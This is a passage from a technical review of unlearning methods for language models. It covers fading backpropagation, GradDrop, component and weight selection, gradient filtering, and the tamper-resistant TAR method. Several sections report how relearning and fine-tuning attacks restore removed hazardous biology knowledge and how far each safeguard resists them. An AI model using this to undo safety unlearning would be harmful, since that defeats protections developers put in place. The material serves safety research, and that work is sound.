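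Sondej and colleagues also use inactivity to explain why some unlearning lasts. They argue that once a neuron is inactive, backpropagation can't restore it. If so, relearning has the same trouble reaching an inactive neuron as unlearning does. The hypothesis therefore works only if relearning can reactivate the neuron through earlier modules, which is plausible but needs its own test.

Two studies propose ways to look for dormant knowledge more directly. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restores an unlearned model's original value vectors layer by layer to test whether changes to those vectors explain the forgetting. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) copies activations from the unlearned model into the original one. Its score is 0 if the original model can still produce the answer from them, and 1 if they harm its predictions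 as much as activations from a model trained without the forget set do. A score of 1 would not rule out a dormant circuit, because if unlearning has moved the residual stream away from the inputs that activate a neuron, the copied activations will not activate that neuron in the original model either.

### How fading backpropagation works

In the backward pass, each MLP computes the gradient at its input and adds it to the gradient already flowing along the residual stream. Fading backpropagation multiplies the MLP's contribution by a factor $c$ between 0 and 1 before adding it. Sondej and colleagues optionally did the same for attention, but left the gradient along the residual connection unscaled. The hope, according to *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, was to do less to disable capabilities downstream and more to remove them directly.

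The model's outputs do not change, because the scaling applies only to the backward pass. One way to implement it is to replace $f(x)$ with

$$f\big(c\,x + (1-c)\,\mathrm{sg}(x)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass and blocks its gradient in the backward pass. The input to $f$ still equals $x$, but only the fraction $c$ of its gradient gets through. Each factor in the product becomes $I + cJ_i$, and for two later modules the sum becomes

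$$I + cJ_1 + cJ_2 + c^2J_2J_1$$

A path through $k$ scaled modules has weight $c^k$. Setting $c = 1$ gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting $c = 0$ for both MLPs and attention leaves only the direct path.

In the example with gains of 2 and 1, setting $c = 0.5$ makes the total $(1 + 1)(1 + 0.5) = 3$ instead of 6. The direct path still contributes 1, so its share rises from one sixth to one third. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had used the same formula on image classifiers to design misleading images that also fool other networks. With one source network, the formula raised the success rate from 36 to 65 percent.

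Fading also changes how much each layer learns. In the example, the gradient at the output of the first module falls from 6 to 3, at the second it falls from 2 to 1.5, and at the third it stays at 1. The later modules therefore receive larger updates relative to the earlier ones. If fading had worked, it would have taken another experiment to tell whether the direct path was responsible or just the shift towards later layers.

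### When the faded gradient points the wrong way

All the gains in that example are positive, so fading changes the size of the gradient but not its sign. A module that counteracts what it receives has a negative gain. Suppose the only later module has a gain of −3. The true gradient is $1 - 3 = -2$, so raising the earlier module's output by a small amount lowers the final value by twice as much. With $c = 0.2$, the faded gradient is $1 - 0.6 = +0.4$, which has the wrong sign.

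If the final value is the score of an answer to be unlearned, descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would change the earlier module's output by $-0.1 \times 0.4 = -0.04$. The score would then change by $-2 \times -0.04 = +0.08$, making the unwanted answer more likely. In this example, the same happens for any $c$ below one third.

Modules that counteract earlier ones are common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open-weight models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the second layer was reacting to the first.

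In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of the next layer's symmetrised Jacobian were negative. Each eigenvalue acts like the gain along one direction in the stream. Along the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5, so the next layer cancelled some of the previous layer's output almost completely and reinforced some of the rest.

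When the gain is −1, the next layer cancels any change in that direction, so the true gradient is zero. Fading with $c = 0.5$ raises this gradient to 0.5, and it lowers the gradient for a gain of +0.5 from 1.5 to 1.25. Fading would therefore put a good part of the update into directions where the next layer cancels it. The sign can reverse only if the gain is below −1, and the first cluster is right at that boundary.

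This calculation is rough because it considers only one later layer and treats directions as if they didn't interact. Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi, but they did not examine the Pythia family, which includes the model in the fading experiment.

### The result and its limits

Sondej and colleagues list fading backpropagation among their failed methods, having found "no evidence of this working better than normal backpropagation". In the text, they report neither the value of $c$ nor a score for the method. A bar chart compares some of the rejected methods, but its caption does not name fading backpropagation, so it is unclear how close the method's results were to those of normal backpropagation.

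The test was also narrow. Sondej and colleagues tried to remove the ability to write Python from pythia-14m, a 14-million-parameter model. They used Python functions as the forget set, stripped of comments so that the model would not unlearn English, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They tested most of their failed methods in isolation, and many without the meta-learning that forms part of MUDMAN, their main method. They acknowledge that they may have missed useful combinations, and that some methods might look better if they measured disruption with capability benchmarks.

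So the result doesn't support fading in one small setting, but it is little evidence of whether the method would work on facts in a large model. Still, it fits their wider experience. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* reports that most modifications of backpropagation made unlearning worse, because the ordinary gradient was so good at identifying which weights to change.

### Possible reasons for the failure

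Sondej and colleagues do not explain why fading brought no benefit, so what follows is conjecture.

The simplest possibility is that the ordinary gradient is hard to improve on. For a small step of a given length, no other direction raises the forget loss faster, so fading causes less forgetting per step. It is worthwhile only if that forgetting is harder to reverse.

A second problem is that indirect paths may lead to the weights that need changing. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier research as showing that recalling a fact involves early MLPs and a small number of late attention heads. In the France example, the early MLP affects the prediction "Paris" only through attention, and perhaps also through other MLPs. Fading attention with $c = 0.2$ removes four fifths of the gradient from a path through even a single attention layer. Fading only the MLPs leaves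 that path at full strength but weakens any path through another MLP. Either way, the method may protect part of the mechanism it is supposed to remove.

Direct updates can also suppress a capability without removing it. With $c = 0$, every module at a given position receives the same gradient at its output, the one from the end of the residual stream. When the target is "Paris", each module learns to write less of whatever raises the score of "Paris". This might remove the fact from a module that was writing "Paris", but a module that had nothing to do with the fact would learn to write the opposite. Its contribution would cancel the original one in the output, while the original stayed in the weights. Removing the indirect paths therefore does not guarantee that the update will target the source of an answer.

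Because of self-repair, the direct effect poorly predicts what an update will achieve. If weakening a module directly lowers an answer's score by 1 but later layers restore 70 percent of the drop, the score falls by only 0.3. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation, at least for small changes, and fading discounts it. However, self-repair gives some support to the dormant-circuit hypothesis. A backup component that contributes little in the intact model may receive little gradient and could take over once unlearning has damaged the main one, but fading would not expose the backup.

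Finally, there may not have been much to gain from fading. Pythia-14m has only six transformer blocks, so its paths are short. If gradients in language models shrink with path length, as they did in the image classifier Veit and colleagues studied, the longest paths contribute little to the update even without fading.

### GradDrop, a related method for measuring effects

Blocking indirect gradients has been more useful for finding important components than for updating them. Kramár and colleagues wanted to know how much each component of a model contributes to a given answer. The reliable way is to replace each component's activation with its value on another prompt and run the model again, but a large model may have billions of activations to test. Attribution patching approximates all of these experiments with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation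 by the gradient:

$$\hat{I}(z) = (z' - z) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

The approximation can badly underestimate a component's total effect when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a true total of 0.1. If the approximation makes the indirect effect 10 percent too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, and an important component looks negligible.

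The remedy that Kramár and colleagues propose is called GradDrop. It sets the gradient through one layer to zero, estimates the effect of every component, and repeats this for each of the $L$ layers in turn. It then combines the absolute values:

$$\hat{c}(z) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{I}_\ell(z)\right|$$

Here $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The sum is divided by $L-1$ because blocking a component's own layer makes its estimate zero. In the example, if a single layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking it gives an estimate of 1. With 36 layers, the combined score is then about 0.04, which is four times the original estimate but still below the true value. The increase moves the component up the ranking.

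In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, GradDrop greatly improved the estimates for the neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly. In two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

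GradDrop blocks one layer at a time, whereas fading weakens them all at once. More importantly, GradDrop can tolerate errors that would ruin a weight update, because it discards the sign of each estimate and a researcher can check the highest-ranked components by replacing their activations. Fading uses the altered gradient to change the weights, so a sign error moves them in the wrong direction.

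Kramár and colleagues also found that GradDrop helps less when they average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to particular prompts. An unlearning update also averages over many examples, so correcting for cancellation may help less there too.

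## Choosing which components to update

Unlearning doesn't have to change every weight. A developer can freeze most of the network and update only chosen layers, matrices or individual weights. Let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for every trainable weight and a 0 for every frozen one. The step on the weights becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot g)$$

where $g$ is the combined gradient and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Fading backpropagation alters the gradient on its way through the network, but freezing does not. The gradient still passes through the frozen layers at full strength, and the developer simply doesn't apply it there.

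The choice of components matters because updating one part of a model can stop it from giving an answer that it stores in a distant part, as in Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment with the two halves of a network. Developers rarely know where a model learned something, but they can look for the place by swapping activations to see which ones change the answer, picking the weights with the largest gradients, or working out how the model produces the answer.

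### Looking a fact up and stating it

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) builds on earlier research on how models recall facts in two stages. When a model is prompted for an athlete's sport, the first stage is fact lookup, in which MLPs in the early and middle layers add the sport to the residual stream at the position of the athlete's name. The second is attribute extraction, in which later attention heads and MLPs carry this information to the end of the prompt and turn it into a word.

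Many methods, including attribution patching and causal tracing, locate a fact by tracing effects on the output. Causal tracing does this by swapping activations between a normal and a corrupted prompt. Guo, Syed and colleagues suspected that these methods favour extraction components. In Gemma-7B, both methods did give their highest scores to late MLPs, although in Gemma-2-9B causal tracing also identified some of the lookup layers.

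The team found the lookup layers for 1,567 athletes by training probes to predict each athlete's sport from the residual stream after each layer. They chose the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact, a dataset of assorted facts, has too many possible answers for such probes, so the team first found the components with a large direct effect on the answer's score, then chose the MLPs that contributed most through those components. The chosen MLPs therefore affect the answer indirectly, through the paths that fading backpropagation weakens.

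They then fine-tuned only the selected components, either to lower the probability of the right answer or to replace it with a false one, with extra loss terms for retained facts and general text. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections all had the same number of weights. Training used sentences to complete, and a multiple-choice test checked whether the change carried over to another format. The first version of *Mechanistic Unlearning* gives these accuracies on the original answers, in percent, where guessing scores 25:

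| Components updated | All basketball players | 16 athletes | 16 CounterFact facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 76.7 | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| Causal tracing | 84.9 | 94.5 | 48.1 |
| Fact lookup | 11.0 | 10.8 | 29.5 |
| Random components | 82.2 | 87.5 | 65.1 |
| All MLPs | 27.9 | 16.6 | 39.0 |
| Whole model | 19.6 | 15.5 | 41.1 |

The two sports columns are for Gemma-7B and the last is for Gemma-2-9B. With attribution patching, accuracy on basketball players fell to zero in the original sentence format, but the edit did little more than stop the model from completing that one sentence. Updating only the lookup layers also did less general damage than updating the whole model. After the edit to 16 athletes, the model scored 61.1 percent on MMLU when only the lookup layers were updated and 57.3 percent when the whole model was.

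Every right answer in the basketball column is "basketball", so a model could score low there just by avoiding the word. The 16 athletes are a better test because they play three different sports, and the model has to tell them apart from other athletes whose sports it should still remember. In the later version, which averages over all three models, editing the lookup layers led models to choose the new answer on this kind of task over 40 percentage points more often than any other selection did.

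The relearning results are less clear. The team retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. They trained for 20 iterations with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. As much as 63 percent of the forgotten information came back after edits chosen by causal tracing, against about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. But the appendix describes updating the whole model, all MLPs or random components as "competitive" on this test. The experiment is therefore good evidence against choosing components by output tracing, but much weaker evidence that editing the lookup layers resists relearning better than editing without selecting components. The other tasks leave this uncertain. The basketball facts came back completely under every selection, since the players all share one answer, and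 CounterFact accuracy recovered by at most 7 percent under any selection.

### Which matrix in each layer

Sondej and colleagues compared types of matrix instead of layers. Their largest model, Llama-3.2-1B, has gated MLPs, in which each neuron has three vectors. For an input $x$, a neuron adds

$$\sigma(k \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\,v$$

to the residual stream. The gate projection holds the vectors $k$, the up projection holds $u$ and the down projection holds $v$. An ungated MLP has no $u$, and its first layer holds $k$.

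For each choice of matrices, the team searched automatically for the best settings, discarded runs that raised retain loss by more than a fixed limit, and measured forget loss after a fixed amount of relearning. Updating the gate projection worked most consistently in Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM-135M. In pythia-14m, which has no gate, the best choice was the first MLP layer, which feeds the activation function as the gate projection does in the other models. The up projection and attention's value and output matrices were other possible targets. Updating the down projection or attention's query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others, harmed performance on retained text so much that the team recommends freezing them. Pythia stores query, key and value in one matrix, so the team could not separate them in that model.

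Their tentative explanation is that only the gate, or the first layer in an ungated MLP, can put a neuron into the inactive state that they believe relearning can't reverse. The gradients show why the gate differs from the other two matrices. With $g$ as the module output gradient,

$$\nabla_v L = \sigma(k \cdot x)(u \cdot x)\,g$$
$$\nabla_u L = \sigma(k \cdot x)(g \cdot v)\,x$$
$$\nabla_k L = \sigma'(k \cdot x)(u \cdot x)(g \cdot v)\,x$$

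If $k \cdot x$ is so negative that both $\sigma$ and its slope $\sigma'$ are zero, all three gradients vanish. An update to $u$ could also silence the neuron by making $u \cdot x$ zero, but $u$ would still receive a gradient, so relearning could switch the neuron back on. The same is true of $v$.

This explains why an attacker might struggle to undo the change, but the change is lasting suppression rather than removal, because $u$ and $v$ can stay unchanged. The explanation is also only approximate for Llama, whose activation function is smooth like GPT-2's. A developer could still combine this finding with the one about lookup layers by updating only the gate projections in the layers that look up the fact.

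### Narrowing the choice by intervention

Working out a mechanism by hand is practical for athletes and their sports but much harder for knowledge of biological weapons. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, automate the search with a method called LOCUS. They pair each hazardous WMDP question, $x_h$, with a rewritten version, $x_b$, that has the same topic and form but a harmless aim. Their score $s$ is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its average score for the other options. If a component has activation $h$ on the hazardous prompt and $b$ on the harmless one, they measure

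$$\text{necessity} = s(x_h) - s(x_h;\, h \leftarrow b)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x_b;\, b \leftarrow h) - s(x_b)$$

Necessity is the fall in the score when the harmless activation replaces the hazardous one. Sufficiency is the rise when the hazardous activation replaces the harmless one. LOCUS adds the two and averages the sum over 128 pairs.

Das and Roy first do this for whole layers and keep the top 20 percent. Within those layers, they test the attention and MLP blocks, again keep the top 20 percent, and then do the same for the individual projection matrices. In the selected matrices, they train only the 1 percent of weights with the largest product of weight and gradient. Gradient size therefore affects only this last step, after they have used interventions to select the matrices.

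Before any training, LOCUS edits these matrices directly. For each pair of prompts, it subtracts the harmless input to the matrix from the hazardous one, then finds the few directions that account for most of the differences. It removes from those directions whatever overlaps with the directions that ordinary text uses most. If the columns of $Q$ are the directions that remain, the new matrix is

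$$W' = W(I - \lambda\,QQ^\top)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, any part of the input that lies along $Q$ no longer affects the matrix's output. Using eight directions instead of one lowered WMDP accuracy from about 52 to 41 percent, and adding more had little further effect. The overlap with ordinary text was 0.19 to 0.32, on a scale where 1 means that ordinary text uses all of the hazardous directions, so some of the capability lies in directions that LOCUS leaves unchanged by design.

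A final 100 training steps are meant to remove whatever the edit missed. Each step subtracts from the forget gradient any component along the gradients from retained text, then updates only the selected weights.

On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1 to 38.9 percent and kept 95.8 percent of the model's general ability across five benchmarks. Gradient ascent on all weights lowered accuracy to a similar 39.8 percent but kept only 87.4 percent of general ability. The separate benchmark scores that Das and Roy report for gradient ascent average about 79 percent, not 87.4, so the summary figures warrant some caution, though the correction would favour LOCUS. Removing biology knowledge barely affected other subjects, lowering the cybersecurity score from 61.7 to 61.2 percent and the chemistry score from 59.9 to 59.3. Results on Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini were similar.

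The choice of components seems to matter. Intervening on the selected modules lowered WMDP accuracy more than intervening on the same number of random modules, especially when few modules were involved. Dropping the localisation stage also hurt the balance between forgetting and general ability more than dropping any other stage. However, the capability was not confined to a few modules, as the top fifth accounted for between 47 and 58 percent of the measured effect, depending on the model.

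Das and Roy then tried to restore the biology knowledge by training LoRA matrices on 100 WMDP questions. After 25 steps, accuracy had risen from 37.8 to 44.5 percent for the Qwen3-8B model unlearned with LOCUS, and from 38.9 to 61.0 percent for the one unlearned with gradient ascent. After 100 steps, the LOCUS model was at 58.4 percent, about three quarters of the way back to the original 64.8, and still rising, so they say that LOCUS delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. Neither the random-module comparison nor the stage-by-stage test measured relearning, so it is unclear whether the delay comes from the choice of components or from the direct edit to the matrices.

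### Choosing by gradient size

Gradients on the forget set take much less compute than thousands of interventions. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) use these gradients to choose blocks of neighbouring layers. They argue that ordinary unlearning mostly alters a few "cover layers", which stop the knowledge from reaching the output. The knowledge survives in other layers, and the cover layers obstruct the gradients needed to erase it. This resembles the dormant-circuit hypothesis, but applies to whole layers instead of neurons.

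Their method, KUnBR, gets round the cover layers by training each block inside a model that doesn't have them:

1. Apply gradient difference to the whole model as a warm-up.
2. Measure each layer's "knowledge density", which is the sum of the absolute values of its gradients on the forget set, averaged over examples.
3. Group the layers into blocks and select those with the highest density, leaving out any block that contains the last two layers.
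4. Move a selected block from the unlearned model into the same position in the original model, and freeze everything else.
5. Apply gradient difference to that block, then return it to the unlearned model.

In the fourth step, the surrounding layers still process the knowledge as they did before unlearning, so the gradient should reach the block unobstructed. As a related remedy, Sondej and colleagues computed the forget gradient once on the original model and kept applying it. This worked well at first, but the stored gradient went out of date as the model changed. KUnBR recomputes the gradient throughout, but in a different model from the one the block returns to.

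Guo, Wen and colleagues tested KUnBR and gradient difference using Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on separate facts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on event dates was 25.9 percent after unlearning with either method. Retraining raised it to 36.0 percent for KUnBR and 68.3 percent for gradient difference. On WMDP, accuracy after retraining was 38.8 percent for KUnBR and 62.4 percent for gradient difference. Since KUnBR without reinsertion is the same as gradient difference, the reinsertion step evidently accounts for much of the improvement. It is less clear whether reinsertion works by unblocking gradients, because training blocks separately could help for other reasons.

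These results are among the best on this test, but they call for caution. On Zephyr-7B, the advantage on WMDP was smaller (42.7 against 52.2 percent), and the advantage on random birthdays disappeared. The gradient difference baseline also seems weak on Llama, because it left birthday accuracy at 64.9 percent before any retraining, whereas Deeb and Roger had used the same method to remove birthdays almost completely. The results also depend heavily on the settings. Across 12 combinations of block size and number of blocks, accuracy on event dates after retraining ranged from 15.2 to 50.0 percent. The lowest score is well below guessing, which suggests a skewed or damaged model more than a missing fact.

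Knowledge density is also an odd name for gradient size. A large gradient means that changing a layer would change the loss quickly, which can happen even if the layer stores nothing about the subject. Guo, Wen and colleagues in effect concede this. They leave out the last two layers, where density rises sharply, because they attribute the rise to producing the output.

*SalUn* (2023) introduced a widely used method that makes the same kind of choice for individual weights. It computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set and updates only the weights with the largest absolute gradients. For image classifiers, it trains the model to give random wrong labels to images in the forget set. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the selection contributes anything. They removed one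 class at a time from ResNet-18 image classifiers by updating either the weights SalUn selects, an equal number of randomly chosen weights, or all the weights, with the same loss, learning rate and number of training passes.

All three versions stopped predicting the forgotten class entirely. To test whether the networks still represented the class internally, Habbati and colleagues averaged the internal features of five images from the class and checked whether its other images lay closest to that average. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they recovered the class 93.2 percent of the time with SalUn's mask, 93.9 percent with the random mask and 93.6 percent with no mask, compared with 41.5 percent for a network trained from scratch without the class. Unlearning had left the internal features of the class almost intact, and the choice of which weights to update made almost no difference.

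One proposed explanation for why different masks give similar results is that the gradient already determines where the change happens. On CIFAR-10, before any masking, the later layers held about 92 percent of the squared gradient on the forget set and about 95 percent on the retain set. Any mask that leaves enough of the later layers trainable would therefore produce much the same update.

They also argue that SalUn picks nearly the same weights whatever the class, but their numbers don't support this. They measured overlap as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Masks for different classes scored 0.397, barely above the 0.333 expected from two random masks that each keep half the weights, so the masks mostly differ. They may differ because they are specific to a class or because they are noisy. Comparing masks from separate samples of the same class would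 help to tell which. The main result holds either way, because it comes from comparing the three trained models.

In a further test, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the classifier head, and trained only the earlier 25 percent of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4 percent, so changes almost anywhere in the network could stop it from predicting the class. A linear probe still identified the class with 96.8 percent recall on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.0 percent after SalUn. They conclude that a better objective would help more than a better choice of weights. However, the probe is an imprecise measure of what the network retained, since it reached 91.8 percent recall even on the network that had never been trained on the class.

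### What would reconcile the findings

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies use "random" differently. In the basketball task, updating random components left the model 95.2 percent accurate on the facts it was supposed to lose, while Habbati and colleagues' random mask worked as well as SalUn's. Their mask spread its trainable weights over every layer, so it didn't exclude any part of the network. Guo, Syed and colleagues chose whole components, so a random choice could miss the ones that mattered. The SalUn result is therefore evidence against choosing individual weights by gradient size, but weaker evidence about whether choosing the right layers helps.

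The targets also differ in how much they share with what the network must keep. A network can recognise a cat partly from features it needs for dogs, which is presumably why the probe did so well on a class the network was never trained on. No choice of weights can remove those features without harming the other classes. An athlete's sport is closer to an arbitrary fact, and a model that has lost the association can't infer it from what else it has learned. If this is right, choosing components should help most with isolated facts and least with skills built from widely shared parts. LOCUS found partial overlap between hazardous and ordinary directions, which would put WMDP somewhere in between.

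Immediate forgetting also doesn't show which components hold the knowledge. Das and Roy cite research from 2025 which found that changing weights other than those identified as holding a piece of knowledge can sometimes make a model forget it. The frozen-layer test on image classifiers suggests the same.

A direct comparison would use one language model, one unlearning loss, the same number of trainable weights and the same limit on damage to retained abilities. Only the choice of weights would vary: lookup layers, modules ranked by causal intervention, weights with the largest gradients, whole modules chosen at random, or random weights scattered across all layers. Retraining on separate facts would then test what each update had removed. If updating the lookup layers or the causally ranked modules removed more than updating the scattered weights, location would matter for removal itself.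 If they removed the same amount, the main benefit of choosing components would be less damage to other abilities.

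## Filtering the update weight by weight

Even within a well-chosen matrix, some weights are safer to change than others. If a weight's unlearning and retain gradients have opposite signs, a step that helps the model forget also weakens the capabilities it should keep. A filter compares the two gradients before each update and drops or corrects the changes that look harmful.

### Measuring the conflict

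For a small step of descent on the unlearning loss, with learning rate $\eta$, the retain loss changes by about

$$L(D_r;\,\theta - \eta g_u) - L(D_r;\,\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_u \cdot g_r$$

The dot product multiplies the two slopes at each weight and adds up the results. Wang and colleagues tracked this quantity on Llama-2-7B and call it the G-effect, short for gradient effect. They also compute it with the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set in place of $g_r$. A good unlearning loss should make the forget-set value strongly negative and keep the value computed with $g_r$ at zero or above. Both are possible if the gradients on the forget and retain data point in somewhat different directions.

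None of the existing unlearning losses that Wang and colleagues examined achieved this without a retain term. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which pushes less on an example as the model becomes less likely to produce it, did much less harm than gradient ascent, but its effect on other data was still negative overall. Even small negative values matter because they accumulate over the steps. The effects were largest in the early layers, where they think unlearning distorts general knowledge. One limitation of the G-effect is that it ignores the curvature of the loss.

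The G-effect also grows with the size of the gradients. Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity, which depends only on direction and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same). *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the cosine similarity dropped sharply during gradient ascent on TOFU while the retain loss rose. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it averaged −0.40 over 100 steps of gradient difference on the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

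The conflict can be much worse than that. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, compared the ordinary gradients of forget and retain images in two small classifiers and found cosine similarities of 0.990 and 0.999. Gradient ascent reverses the forget gradient, so the unlearning update pointed almost exactly opposite to the update that would reduce loss on the retain images. After much longer training, when the classifiers had "grokked" (made a late jump in accuracy on new images), the similarities fell to 0.521 and 0.426, and unlearning did less damage.

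These numbers limit what filtering can do. At a cosine of −0.99, the part of the unlearning gradient perpendicular to the retain gradient is only 14 percent of the unlearning gradient's length, compared with 90 percent at −0.426. Liang and Li's task was hard because the images to forget came from the same classes as some of the images to keep, but hazardous and ordinary biology may be just as close.

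### Projection and masking

One way to remove the conflict comes from continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and must not lose the earlier ones. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, store a few examples of the earlier tasks. Each time the network learns from new data, they look for the update closest to the ordinary one that does not raise the average loss on the stored examples. In unlearning, forgetting takes the place of the new task and the retain set takes the place of the stored examples:

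$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \lVert \tilde g - g_u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g \cdot g_r \ge 0$$

If $g_u \cdot g_r$ is already zero or positive, the update stays as it is. Otherwise the solution is a projection, which subtracts the part of $g_u$ that lies along $g_r$:

$$\tilde g = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_r}{g_r \cdot g_r}\, g_r$$

Sondej and colleagues use a simpler rule, which they call disruption masking. It keeps the unlearning slope for a weight if that slope has the same sign as the retain slope, and sets it to zero if not.

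Suppose a model has four weights, with $g_u = (3, -2, 1, -1)$ and $g_r = (1, 2, -2, -1)$. The products are 3, −4, −2 and 1, so the dot product is −2. Since $g_r \cdot g_r = 10$, projection adds $0.2\,g_r$ to the unlearning gradient. Masking keeps the first and last slopes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first-order changes in the two losses are:

| Update | Vector | Change in retain loss | Change in unlearning loss |
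|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | (3, −2, 1, −1) | +0.20 | −1.50 |
| Projection | (3.2, −1.6, 0.6, −1.2) | 0 | −1.46 |
| Masking | (3, 0, 0, −1) | −0.40 | −1.00 |

Projection keeps the step from changing the retain loss and preserves almost all of the forgetting. Masking loses a third of the forgetting, but the step also lowers the retain loss. On these figures, projection looks better for anyone who only wants to avoid raising the retain loss.

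Projection still changes the second and third weights in the harmful direction, and the changes to the other two weights offset this only for this exact retain gradient. If the next batch of retain text has the gradient $(0.5, 2, -2, -0.5)$, with the same signs but different sizes, the projected step raises the loss on that batch by 0.22, while the masked step still lowers it by 0.2. To first order, masking does not raise the retain loss as long as the signs are right, even if the sizes are wrong.

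Neither rule gives any guarantee for larger steps. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) works out what is left after projection:

$$\Delta L(D_r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\; \tilde g^\top H\, \tilde g$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss. Doubling the learning rate quadruples this term. A masked step has a term of the same kind, though it also has a first-order improvement to set against it.

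The retain gradient of a well-trained model should be close to zero, so its signs on any one batch could be mostly noise, and the mask would then drop a random half of the update. In the experiments by Sondej and colleagues, the signs did agree for about half of the weights. But a suitable learning rate should make up for most of the effect of dropping a random half, and tuning the learning rate for runs without the mask did not close the gap with the masked runs.

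### Evidence from larger models

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, which describes the same research, reports that A-GEM helped but did "not go far enough", and that masking did better. Xiao and colleagues made a more detailed comparison on Zephyr-7B, using a variant called SAGO. Like masking, SAGO uses the unlearning slope where the signs agree, but where they conflict it uses the retain slope instead of zero. With equal weighting, the example above would give $(3, 2, -2, -1)$.

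They added each filter to gradient difference and tuned the settings to make the forgetting as similar as possible. These are the accuracies for the biology part of WMDP, in percent:

| Update | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| Projection over the whole model | 24.8 | 51.0 |
| Projection within each module | 24.5 | 53.0 |
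| SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 |

General ability improves as the filter becomes finer, from the whole model to modules to single weights, but most of the gain comes from using any filter at all. The gain also starts from a very low baseline, since gradient difference alone had reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. RMU kept it at 50.1 percent without filtering gradients.

Weight-by-weight filtering had a bigger advantage over projection when Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to forget 50 famous people and still answer questions about people related to them. With gradient ascent as the unlearning loss, the score on the related people was 18.8 after projection and 32.1 after SAGO, though the model forgot slightly less with SAGO. The forget and retain sets overlap most in tasks like this. Xiao and colleagues ran no relearning test, so their results are evidence that filtering reduces disruption, but not that it removes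 any knowledge.

### Training against a copy that relearns

If the dormant-circuit hypothesis is right, filtering alone won't be enough, because a filter can't create a gradient for a circuit that receives none. Meta-learning is an attempt to solve this by accounting for later fine-tuning during training. For unlearning, this means computing the gradient on a copy of the model that has just relearned the capability.

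Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known version, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first apply an ordinary safeguard, which for hazardous knowledge scrambles the model's internal representations. Then, 750 times, they copy the model, fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, and measure a loss on the copy that is low when this attack has failed. Each time, they update the original model using the gradient of this loss together with a retain gradient.

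If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\delta$, the loss is $L_{TR}(\theta + \delta)$. Its exact gradient would include how $\delta$ depends on $\theta$, which would require backpropagating through all 64 steps. TAR treats $\delta$ as a constant, so it takes the gradient at the copy's weights and applies it to the original weights.

The choice of loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the copy's ordinary loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Maximising entropy, which makes the copy's predictions as uncertain as possible, eventually held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

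On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 70.5 to 28.1 percent. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, accuracy averaged 35.2 percent, compared with 64.9 for RMU. TAR also lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects the model was supposed to keep, from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. It was less resistant to fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, and to some learning rates outside the range used in its training.

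### MUDMAN step by step

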